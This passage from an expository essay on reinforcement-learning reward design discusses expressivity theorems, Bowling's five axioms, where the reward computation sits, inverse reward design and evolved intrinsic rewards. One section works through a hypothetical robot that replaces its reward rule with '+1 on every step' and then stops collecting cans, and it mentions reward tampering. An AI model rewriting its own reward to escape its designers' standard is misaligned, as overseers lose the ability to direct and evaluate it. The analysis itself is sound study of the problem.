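A reward function can sometimes express a task if we weaken the requirement slightly. Suppose the report may use any combination of British and American spelling except American in both parts. Alice can't make the three acceptable policies equally good and AA worse, because by the equation above AA would have to tie with them. But if she only needs each acceptable policy to beat AA, she can give 1 for British spelling and 0 for American in each part. The values are then 2 for BB, 1 for each mixed policy and 0 for AA. This reward function adds a preference for BB that Alice didn't have.

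Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that take a task and an environment and either return a suitable reward function or report that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard methods can solve a list of such inequalities efficiently. If the reward may take only a few values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

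They ran one of these algorithms on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers wouldn't necessarily want a random set of policies, so these results don't show how often they run into the problem in practice. The results do suggest that the report-writing example isn't a rare exception.

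Another of their theorems, which bears on Turner's paint, is that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both. If Alice doesn't know which environment Bob will be in, she may not be able to write the reward function in advance.

### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues asked which goals the reward hypothesis holds for. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward function can express the goal if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory.

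Completeness requires you to compare every pair of options, though you may judge two options equally good. Transitivity means that if you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you must prefer the apple to the chocolate. Independence means that mixing the same third option into both choices doesn't change your preference. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Continuity means that if you rank the banana between the apple and the chocolate, there must be some weighted coin, with an apple on one side and chocolate on the other, that you would find exactly as good as the banana.

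If a preference satisfies these four axioms, there is a score $u$ whose expected value ranks all gambles in the same order as the preference. The utility-difference formula turns $u$ into rewards, so the reward hypothesis already holds, provided the reward may depend on the whole history.

The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, gets rid of the history. Take two possible futures, $A$ and $B$, and put the same first step $t$ in front of both. The axiom requires that

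$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step but not on the futures. If $A$ scores 10 and $B$ scores 4, a step with $\gamma(t) = 0.5$ shrinks the difference from 6 to 3. A first step can make the choice between the two futures matter less, or not at all, but it can't reverse it. Under all five axioms, the score of a history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

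$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

so the reward $r(t)$ depends on that step alone.

The report-writing standard breaks the fifth axiom. The better spelling for part two, British or American, is whichever one part one used. The first step can therefore reverse the preference, which no $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 can do. Remembering the first choice solves this problem because it makes "part two after British" and "part two after American" different states.

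The theorem also explains the maze example. The reward in the last formula is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Adding 100 to the utility of every complete outcome doesn't change any preferences, but adding even 1 to the reward for every step can, because it raises the scores of long histories more than those of short ones.

An agent can also need memory when the standard penalizes risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the standard is the mean minus a penalty times the variance, the second policy is better when the penalty is larger than 2. To follow that policy, the agent must remember the first reward,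 and no Markov reward on the original states can make the policy optimal. As before, adding the first reward to the state solves the problem in this case.

### Several aims at once

To combine several aims in a single reward, a designer has to set exchange rates between them. Bowling and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of an automated taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the reward drops by 1 for each minute of delay and by 3 for each kilowatt-hour used, the taxi should use up to a third of a kilowatt-hour to save a minute. Choosing the rates may be very hard, but the theorem implies that they exist if the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms. So anyone who makes the common objection to the reward hypothesis, that one number can't hold the many things people and animals want, has to say which axiom fails.

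One candidate is completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea that some values have no common measure. Happiness and justice may be like this, and so may a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Someone who can't rank the walk and the breakfast isn't necessarily indifferent between them. If the two had exactly equal scores, adding a coin to the breakfast would make it the better option. Many people would still be unable to choose, which suggests that the scores weren't equal and that perhaps there weren't any. Abel and his coauthors don't want to abandon reward for this reason, but they want designers to notice that writing a reward function means accepting all five axioms.

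An alternative is to give the agent several rewards and never add them up. This can express more standards than one number can, though Bowling and colleagues note that the extra standards always violate at least one axiom. It also only postpones the comparison, because the agent still has to choose an action. If one action gives (3, 1) on two scales and another gives (1, 3), either the designer supplies a rule for choosing between them or some detail of the algorithm determines the choice.

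Hamidi and Deacon object on biological grounds. They grant that having several drives doesn't by itself defeat the hypothesis, since a formula like Keramati and Gutkin's can combine the drives, and the state can include anything that changes their relative importance. But they argue that completeness fails for the aim behind all the drives, which is to survive and reproduce. Evolution produces organisms that live in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. They regard survival as a threshold, with nothing to maximize beyond it.

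This isn't a very convincing argument against completeness. The axiom concerns one agent's preferences between its own possible histories, and a grasshopper can have those without ranking itself against grass. A threshold isn't a counterexample either, because a score of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying lets us compare every pair of histories, even if most of them tie.

Their other argument is better. A body has limits that it must not cross, so an animal may want as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death within a fixed budget. Engineers write goals in this form too, and Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can break independence and continuity. Suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places, and its risk budget is 1% a day on average:

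| Place | Food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 10 | 2% |
| Hedge | 4 | 1% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |

The meadow is over budget, so the hedge is better. If each is mixed half and half with the burrow, the meadow mixture gives 5 food at a 1% risk and the hedge mixture gives 2 food at a 0.5% risk. Both mixtures are within budget, and the meadow mixture is better. This violates independence, which requires that mixing both options with the burrow not change which one is better.

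The animal does best by tossing a coin each morning, going to the meadow on heads and staying in the burrow on tails. No single reward makes this the only optimal policy. Suppose the reward is the food minus 5 for every percentage point of risk. The meadow and the burrow then both score 0 and the hedge scores −1, so tossing a coin is optimal, but so is going to the meadow every day, which breaks the budget. With a smaller penalty the meadow scores highest, and with a larger one the burrow does.

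A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a budget misdescribes what the animal needs. Death is an outcome, so a reward function can attach a large penalty to it, and the resulting preferences satisfy independence. But they also allow the animal to accept a higher risk whenever there is enough food on offer, which a budget is meant to forbid. The penalty seems at least as plausible as the budget for a wild animal. The objection to the hypothesis still holds, though, for a machine that has to keep its average emissions under a legal limit, because its designer wants a limit rather than a penalty.

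Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have shown that people regularly violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Bowling and colleagues don't claim that their axioms describe how people behave, and they reply that someone can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. That is fair, but it means their theorem covers only the goals that fit the axioms, which may be fewer than "all of what we mean by goals and purposes."

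### What a reward of 7 means

Abel and Ho trace the meaning of a reward of 7 to preferences. Borrowing from the study of language, they treat rewards as syntax, like the words of a sentence, and preferences as what the rewards mean. Two reward functions that rank all policies in the same way mean the same thing, just as "Rex chased the cat" means the same as "the cat was chased by Rex."

The meaning of a sequence of rewards also depends on how they are combined, so someone has to choose a way of combining them before they can rank anything. Abel and Ho ask what the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 means. If we add up the rewards, it is better than 3, 0, 0, 1, by 5 to 4. If we discount by half at each step, it is worse, by 2 to 3.125.

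Other languages for goals can express things that a Markov reward can't. Abel and Ho list several, including temporal logic, which has words for "eventually" and "until," and programs that compute a reward from what has happened so far. Markov rewards, however, are easy to compute with, because an algorithm can work out the value of each state from the reward for one step and the values of the states that follow, without going back over the history.

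The effect of adding 7 to the reward on every step also depends on the task. In an endless discounted task, it doesn't change which policies are better, because every policy's return rises by the same amount. In the maze, it makes the agent wander until its time is nearly up.

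## Does the reward come from the environment or from the agent?

In most reinforcement learning software, the environment's code computes the reward. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, gives the example of balancing a pole on a cart. The original program and the current version in Gymnasium, a collection of test environments, both define the reward in the environment's code. But in an animal, nerve cells inside the body act as the critic. Researchers disagree about whether the critic belongs to the agent or the environment, partly because they draw the line between the two in different places.

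### The limit of the agent's control

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors belong to its environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and eyes. The agent is only the part that makes the choices. They accept that the reward is presumably computed inside the body, but they still treat that computation as external to the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

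One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It gets +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The battery is inside the robot's casing, but it belongs to the environment because the robot can't recharge it by deciding that it is full. The penalty also belongs to the environment, because the robot can't change it to zero by deciding that a flat battery doesn't matter.

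The agent may still know everything about the reward. Someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it, and the can-collecting robot could know its exact reward function and still face a hard problem.

Even the penalty for an agent's own computation can be set outside the agent. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that keeps a solar panel pointed at the sun. Its computation uses electricity that could have gone to the grid, so its reward is the energy gathered minus the energy used for computing. In the paper's experiments on Atari games, each decision reduced the agent's reward by a fixed amount. The agent could not change that amount, but it could choose how long to repeat an action before deciding again. It made 3.6 decisions per second on average, against 12 for a standard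 agent, and scored higher in 75% of the games.

The boundary between agent and environment can also depend on the purpose for which it is drawn. Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, forces on the tyres, or choices of where to go. They add that a complicated robot may contain several agents, with a high-level agent's decisions forming part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

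### A critic inside the body

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, agent and environment, and the reward comes from the environment. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) calls this diagram seriously misleading for anyone comparing it with reward in animals, and uses three boxes instead. The external environment sends sensations to an internal environment, which contains the critic. The internal environment sends states and rewards to the agent, and turns the agent's decisions into actions on the external environment. The agent and the internal environment together make up the organism.

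When an animal drinks, the water comes from the external environment, but the animal's dopamine system or some other part of its body produces the reward. On this view, all rewards are internal, including the reward for food. Singh and colleagues therefore drop the distinction between internal and external reward, but they still distinguish doing something for a specific outcome, such as food, from doing it because it is interesting.

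Barto is an author of both the textbook and this paper, and the two accounts are compatible. One line runs around the body and the other around what the agent controls, and the critic is between them:

| Part of the can-collecting robot | Inside the body? | Can the agent change it at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of where to search | yes | yes |
| Battery level | yes | no |
| Rule of +1 per can, −3 for a rescue | yes, if it runs on board | no |
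| Cans in the office | no | no |

### Reward as part of the percept

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) reach the same arrangement by asking how an agent finds out what its goal is. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one goal. The designer could explain the goal in words, but the agent would have to understand language, so this wouldn't work even with a dog. They therefore add a channel that carries a single number indicating how good the agent's current situation is.

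"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats the reward as part of the percept. In one example, the possible percepts are (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3) and (roasting, 0.0), where the second entry is the reward. The agent always has the same narrow goal, to collect reward, but the environment can give that reward for winning a game or solving a puzzle.

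Legg and Hutter acknowledge that someone has to decide that a state such as "warm" earns a reward of 1. They write that a universe has no notion of reward for particular agents, and that a reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state. They consider moving the interpretation into the agent, since pain is built into people. But an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. They conclude that a model with three parts would be more accurate, in which neither the agent nor the environment contains the goal system, the part that turns the environment's state into rewards. They include the goal system in the environment only because this is enough for their purposes.

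### Goldberg's objection

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, argues that the world only changes state and the agent translates the change into a reward. The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* agrees, and credits Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii with stating the view well. It compares reward to colour. Photons exist in the world, but the brain constructs colour from the signals it receives. Similarly, the post argues, an agent has to infer rewards from changes in the world, so the reward mechanism should be part of the agent.

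The comparison with colour does little to settle whether reward comes from the environment or the agent. Nobody can decide to see a ripe tomato as blue, so by Sutton and Barto's rule colour vision also belongs to the environment, even though it happens in the brain. The post shows that the translation happens inside the body, but Sutton and Barto had already accepted that.

Goldberg's claim about the world is stronger. When White checkmates Black, the same position is worth +1 to White and −1 to Black. To keep reward in the environment, a programmer has to give the environment a separate reward rule for each player. This works, but the rules describe the players' goals, not chess. Legg and Hutter's separate goal system describes the situation better, as one board and two goal systems.

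### Can an agent rewrite its own translation?

Goldberg also holds that agents should be able to change how they translate events into reward. This conflicts directly with Sutton and Barto's reason for placing the reward computation outside the agent's control.

Suppose the can-collecting robot picks up 0.4 cans per step on average and never runs flat. With a discount of 0.9, its return is 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. It then gets the option of replacing its reward rule with "+1 on every step, whatever happens." Whether it should depends on which rule grades the change:

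- Under the new rule, the return after the change is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The robot should make the change, and afterwards every policy earns 10, so it has no reason to pick up another can.
- Under the old rule, a robot that stops collecting cans earns 0, which is worse than 4. The robot should refuse.

In the first case, the reward no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad. In the second, the robot could change the rule but has no reason to make this change, and the old rule still acts as a fixed standard. Neither case involves an agent that freely chooses its own standard and still has something to learn from it.

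People do change what they find rewarding, however. Someone may take up running for their health and come to enjoy it. Similarly, the can-collecting robot might have a planner that rewards its wheel controller for reaching the kitchen in the morning and the printer room in the afternoon. The planner chooses this reward, but the controller receives it as part of its environment. The planner also needs a basis for choosing between the rooms. If a third agent supplies that basis, that agent needs one too, so the chain has to end in a rule that no part of the robot chose.

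Goldberg is therefore right if he means that an organism can revise some of its rewards using its other rewards as the standard. Sutton and Barto rule out only arbitrary change. In Mathewson's version of the internal view, which respects this limit, the agent evaluates reward within itself but can't directly modify the reward function during its lifetime, because an outer process of evolution constructs it. Whether a real machine can be prevented from accessing its own reward computation is a separate question, discussed later under reward tampering.

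### What moving the critic changes

The learning algorithm doesn't depend on where the critic is. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Singh and colleagues use in their experiments, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it updates the estimate with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,]$$

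Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 3, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.17, whether the reward came from a game's code or from a function on a robot's own computer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) say in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* that the reward function could be inside the agent, or its output could arrive as a special number in each observation, and that the choice doesn't affect their framing.

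The environment can also apply the discount instead of the agent. With a discount of 0.9, the taxi's rewards of +2, −5 and +10 become 2, −4.5 and 8.1. If the environment sends these discounted rewards, the agent can add them up to get the same return, 5.6. Bowling and colleagues do this when a designer supplies the reward. Legg and Hutter do something similar by requiring the total reward from any environment to be at most 1, so that the agent needs no discount.

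Where the reward is located matters to people who compare or reuse agents. Mathewson points out that a reward in the environment allows a fair comparison, because every agent is judged by the same definition of success. If one chess program gives itself 1 for a win and another gives itself 100, their totals don't show which plays better. If the reward is in the agent, nobody has to design one for each environment. Mathewson considers this important for robots outside the laboratory, where we don't program the environment.

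Each arrangement therefore makes agents general in a different way. If the reward comes from outside, the same agent can switch from ordinary chess to selfmates without any change to its code. An agent with a built-in reward function would need its code changed to make that switch, but it can still have a goal in places that weren't designed to provide rewards, such as an ordinary building.

Moving the line can also change what a theorem guarantees about a program. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows this for the processing of images, such as shrinking an Atari screen before the agent uses it. In a simplified example, two situations are equally common, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and there is only one action. The agent can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that blurs them together counts as part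 of the environment, there is only one situation and the prediction is exactly right. A standard theorem then guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the blurring counts as part of the agent, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each situation, for a mean squared error of 0.25, and the same theorem guarantees only

$$0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$$

The program earns 0.5 in either case. Jiang's example is a reason not to treat the boundary between agent and environment as only a matter of convention when proving things about an agent, although it doesn't involve moving the critic.

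### When the observer sees something else

Bowling and colleagues distinguish two kinds of goal by whose observations the reward depends on. With a subjective goal, the agent observes the reward or can compute it from its observations. With an objective goal, an outside observer, who may see more than the agent does, provides the reward based on a separate stream of observations. The goal is still the designer's, so "objective" here doesn't mean impartial.

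For example, a delivery robot can throw parcels onto the doormat or set them down gently. Throwing is faster, so the robot delivers 20 parcels a day instead of 15, but 30% of the thrown parcels break inside their boxes. The robot's camera can't detect this damage because it shows only the outside of the box.

| Source of the reward | Throwing | Setting down | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's camera: +1 per box on a mat | 20 | 15 | throwing |
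| The customer: +1 per unbroken item | 14 | 15 | setting down |

The robot never sees a broken vase in either case. With the customer's reward it can still learn to set parcels down, because the reward averages 0.7 for thrown parcels and 1 for the others. The customer's reward provides information that isn't in the camera image. As with the blue wall, a reward computed from the image couldn't provide that information.

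An observer can also miss things. If the robot scratches the door frame while the customer is out, its camera may record the damage, but the customer's reward won't include it until somebody notices. *Reward Function Design*, a post about AI systems that learn in a brain-like way, uses the term "behaviorist rewards" for reward functions that depend only on what is visible from outside the agent. The critic in an animal's body, however, can respond to things no bystander can see, such as low blood sugar.

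The five axioms also apply to objective goals, but there they concern the designer's preferences over the designer's own observations. A reward can therefore depend only on the customer's latest observation and still look erratic to the robot, which gets 1 for one box on a mat and 0 for an identical box.

### Reward as an instruction or as evidence

So far the agent's job has been to maximize the reward. The agent can instead try to achieve a person's goal without fully knowing what it is, using the reward as evidence about that goal.

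Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed two versions of this idea. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016), a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. In inverse reward design (2017), the robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. The horn-blowing taxi in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* similarly uses people's reactions as evidence.

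Suppose a garden robot carries tools from a shed to a greenhouse. Its designer tested it in a garden with only grass and gravel, and set a reward of −1 per minute. The robot now works in a garden with a flower bed. Going around the bed takes 6 minutes and crossing it takes 4. The reward function has no term for flowers.

A robot that maximizes the written reward crosses the bed, since −4 is better than −6. A robot that uses inverse reward design first asks why the designer would have written this function. Let $\tilde R$ be the written reward function, $R^*$ the one the designer really wants, and $\pi_{\tilde R}$ the best policy under $\tilde R$ in the test garden. The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the place where they test them:

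$$P(\tilde R \mid R^*) \propto e^{\beta J_{R^*}(\pi_{\tilde R})}$$

The test garden had no flowers, so the value of a flower doesn't affect any return there. The designer was therefore just as likely to write −1 per minute if trampling flowers is terrible as if it is harmless. This means the written function is no evidence that flowers are worthless, and the robot has to rely on what it believed about them before reading the function.

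Say it began with a 20% chance that crossing the bed does damage as bad as 20 lost minutes, and an 80% chance that it does none. It can also spend a minute asking the owner. The expected costs, in minutes, are:

| Option | Written reward taken literally | Written reward as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bed | 4 | 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 |
| Go around | 6 | 6 |
| Ask first | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.4 |

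The other robot asks the owner before acting, but the literal robot crosses the flower bed because it treats the reward function as already defining what the flowers are worth, so the owner's answer would not change what it does.

The evidence reading also gives a version of Goldberg's proposal that withstands the objection about self-grading. After asking, the garden robot can revise its translation of "crossed the flower bed" from 0 to −20 because the new number may better fit a goal outside the robot, but it can't make crossing the bed harmless by deciding that it is.

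However, the advantage depends on the robot's initial beliefs. If it had initially believed there was a 5% chance of damage, the expected cost would be 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5 for crossing and 1 + 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 6 = 5.1 for asking. It would walk across the flowers without asking, just like the literal robot. A designer who never thought about flowers may not have given the robot any doubts about them either.

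## Should the reward be the same as the standard it serves?

The garden robot's reward differed from what its designer wanted because the designer forgot about flowers. A designer can also make the two differ on purpose. The standard measures how well an agent does, but the agent learns from the reward, and the reward that expresses the standard most directly may be hard to learn from. In evolution, the standard is how many descendants an animal leaves, but an animal rewarded only when a grandchild is born would starve before it learned to eat.

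Singh and colleagues, whose diagram put the critic inside the body, turned the choice of reward into a search problem. They score an agent's whole life with a fitness function $F$, which plays the part of the standard. The agent never receives that score. It learns from a reward function $r$, and the researchers look for the $r$ that leads to the highest fitness. A longer article, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the definition as

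$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm, and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could use. To evaluate a reward function $r$ from this set, we draw an environment $E$ at random from a distribution $P$, let the agent act and learn there using $r$, and score the resulting history $h$. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score.

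The score covers the agent's whole life, including the early period when it performs badly, so a reward that helps the agent learn quickly has an advantage over one that leads to the same behavior more slowly. The optimal reward also depends on the agent, so a different learner may need a different one. If $R_A$ includes a reward that copies fitness, the optimal reward by definition can't do worse than that copy. The experiments test whether it does better, and what it rewards.

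### Why a hungry agent needs a penalty for thirst

The hungry-thirsty world is a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. For each lifetime, the program puts food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step.

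The agent learns by Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Its reward function is just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions, and this one led to the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

They compared it with "fitness-based" reward functions, which give one reward for steps that add to fitness and another for all other steps, and so ignore thirst. Many functions produced higher fitness than the best of these, and all of them penalized being thirsty while hungry. Fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04, the difference between −0.01 and −0.05.

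A fitness-based reward makes drinking worthwhile only because it lets the agent eat later. On the step when the agent first drinks, the reward is the same as if it had walked into a wall. With the thirst penalty, the reward rises by 0.04 as soon as the agent drinks.

The penalty also has to be small. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a 20-step round trip to the food gives the agent 4 meals and 10 steps without thirst. If a meal is worth 1 and each step without thirst is worth $p$, the trip earns $4 + 10p$. Standing next to the water and drinking for 20 steps earns $20p$, which is more than the trip earns if $p$ exceeds 0.4. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best reward function did, but those agents ate too little.

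The simplest fitness-based functions, which give a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. The researchers think this is probably because the agent's estimates start near 0. A reward of 0 leaves an estimate of 0 unchanged, but with a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of −0.01 lowers the estimate for the action just taken to −0.001. The actions the agent hasn't tried then look better, so it tries one of them.

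Subtracting a constant from every reward in an endless discounted task doesn't change which policy is best. Surprisingly, two reward functions that rank all policies the same way can still lead to very different lifetimes for the agent.

### Practising on empty boxes

In a similar grid, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes in random corners. When the agent opens a closed box, the box stays half-open for one step and then opens fully. The agent can eat only during the half-open step, because the prey then escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

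In one version of the experiment, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could add to fitness during that time. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave an agent that had just eaten 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. It gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening an empty box raised a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 for one step.

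That was enough to make the agent practise finding and opening the boxes, and once food appeared it ate at a nearly constant rate. Under the best fitness-based reward, the agent still had to learn after step 10,000 that opening boxes leads to food.

The practice also led to a better routine. An open box takes 10 steps to close on average, and the walk between boxes usually takes less, so an agent does best by going back and forth and eating from both. The fitness-based agent mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. But too much reward for opening boxes was also harmful here. Agents with some reward functions kept both boxes open even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

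These worlds are tiny, and the researchers could simulate thousands of lives in them. The value of 0.04 is specific to this learner in this grid. More generally, a useful reward can give credit for something that has no direct value under the standard.

### The benefit comes from the agent's limits

An agent with unlimited time and computing power wouldn't need a reward for water, because it could work out from the fitness function alone that drinking leads to eating. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested the idea that a separate reward helps by making up for the agent's limitations.

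Their agent is a bird that looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid, where walls separate the rows into three corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans by looking $d$ steps ahead in a model that it learns from experience. If the worm is more than $d$ steps away, a reward for eating gives the bird no reason to choose one direction over another.

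Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently. If $c$ is the number of steps since it last took a given action in a given square, the bonus is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

so it is 0 for repeating the action immediately, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. The bonus leads the bird to search the corridors systematically.

The bird never needs to plan more than 8 steps ahead to reach a worm, so at a planning depth of 8 or more, it does best with the designer's own goal as its reward, and the bonus can't help. At a depth of 0, the bird moves at random whatever its reward is. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

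Looking further ahead can't help if the bird lacks information. In another version, the bird could see a worm only when standing on the same square, and it had no memory of which corridors it had checked. Singh and colleagues report that over 10,000 steps in this setup, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms with the designer's goal as its reward, 60.5 when it moved at random, and 408.7 with the best reward they found. With the designer's goal, the bird got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before. The best reward gave eating a weight of only 0.147 and the bonus a weight of 0.989, so an action the bird hadn't taken for ten steps earned about six times as much as a meal.

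Sorg and colleagues also gave the bird a model that was wrong about certain places. One world had a dark room whose two squares looked identical to the bird. Another had a fan that blew it away from the worm. The reward included a penalty for entering places where the model made errors, and a bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried, so that it would build a model to begin with. The results, in worms per step, were:

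| World | Designer's goal as reward | Best reward found | Strong reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the dark room and fan worlds, the best rewards made the bird take the long way around, and it did almost as well as the reference agent. The reward tuned for the dark room also scored 0.0782 in the fan world, so it was useful outside the dark room too.

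Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a separate reward. The experiment on planning depth supports this in one small world, but doesn't prove it in general. Using a separate reward also takes extra work, because somebody has to find it. The researchers did this by simulating the agent with many candidate rewards, so they needed a simulator and had to know the designer's goal exactly.

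### Hunger, pain and curiosity

On this account, hunger and pain are rewards that evolution found by a similar search. A meal, a burn and a child's game all affect how many descendants an animal leaves, but usually long afterward and through many other events. Pain follows a burn immediately, and it is useful in nearly every environment, just as the thirst penalty was useful wherever the food and water were. The animal then learns the local details, such as which plants sting.

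Singh and colleagues point out that even sex is only a predictor of evolutionary success, though a more direct one than childhood play. They quote Samuelson and Swinkels's argument that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by simply maximizing its expected number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better by valuing intermediate things like eating and sex. Hunger can also depend on the state of the body, as in Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward.

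Psychologists call behaviour "intrinsically motivated" when an animal does it for its own sake. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity is as much a built-in reward as hunger, and that the two differ only in how directly they serve reproduction. They review evidence against an older theory that animals explore only because exploring has led to food or safety in the past. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it leads to food or safety. Exploring also stays appealing when no food follows, whereas a learned association with food would fade.

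A curiosity reward still contains a standard. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, describe a version by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewards an agent for improving its predictions, not for making correct ones. Suppose an agent can watch a clock it understands perfectly, random static on a screen, or a new toy. It looks four times and makes these made-up errors:

| What it watches | Errors | Total reward for accuracy (1 − error) | Total reward for error | Total reward for improvement |
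|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Toy | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

An agent rewarded for accurate predictions watches the clock forever. If it is rewarded for surprise, it watches the static, which never becomes predictable. It prefers the toy only if it is rewarded for improving its predictions, and only while it still has something to learn about the toy.

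The standard for curiosity is "predict better than you did before." Like any standard for predictions, it doesn't indicate which outcomes are good, so designers usually combine curiosity with a reward for the task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes a weighted sum of the two as the main approach. The designer therefore again has to choose how much weight to give each.

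Other intrinsic rewards use other standards. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews several that an agent can compute from its own observations. One is empowerment, which measures how much the agent's choice of action can affect what happens next. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different next states the agent can reach. An agent with four possible moves has an empowerment of 2 bits in the middle of a grid. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent in place, so it can reach only three states and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits.

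The standard is roughly "keep your options open." An agent can meet it by staying in a small area with many reachable states and never exploring the rest of the world. Belikov argues that each of these rewards has characteristic failures. Belikov's proposed experiments, which have not yet been run, would combine the rewards and put agents in worlds with limited energy, where they can't stay in one place forever.

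### Paying for progress without paying for circles

The rewards for water and for opening boxes can change which policy is best, so a designer who sets them wrong may end up with an agent that never leaves the water. The designer can add guidance without this risk.

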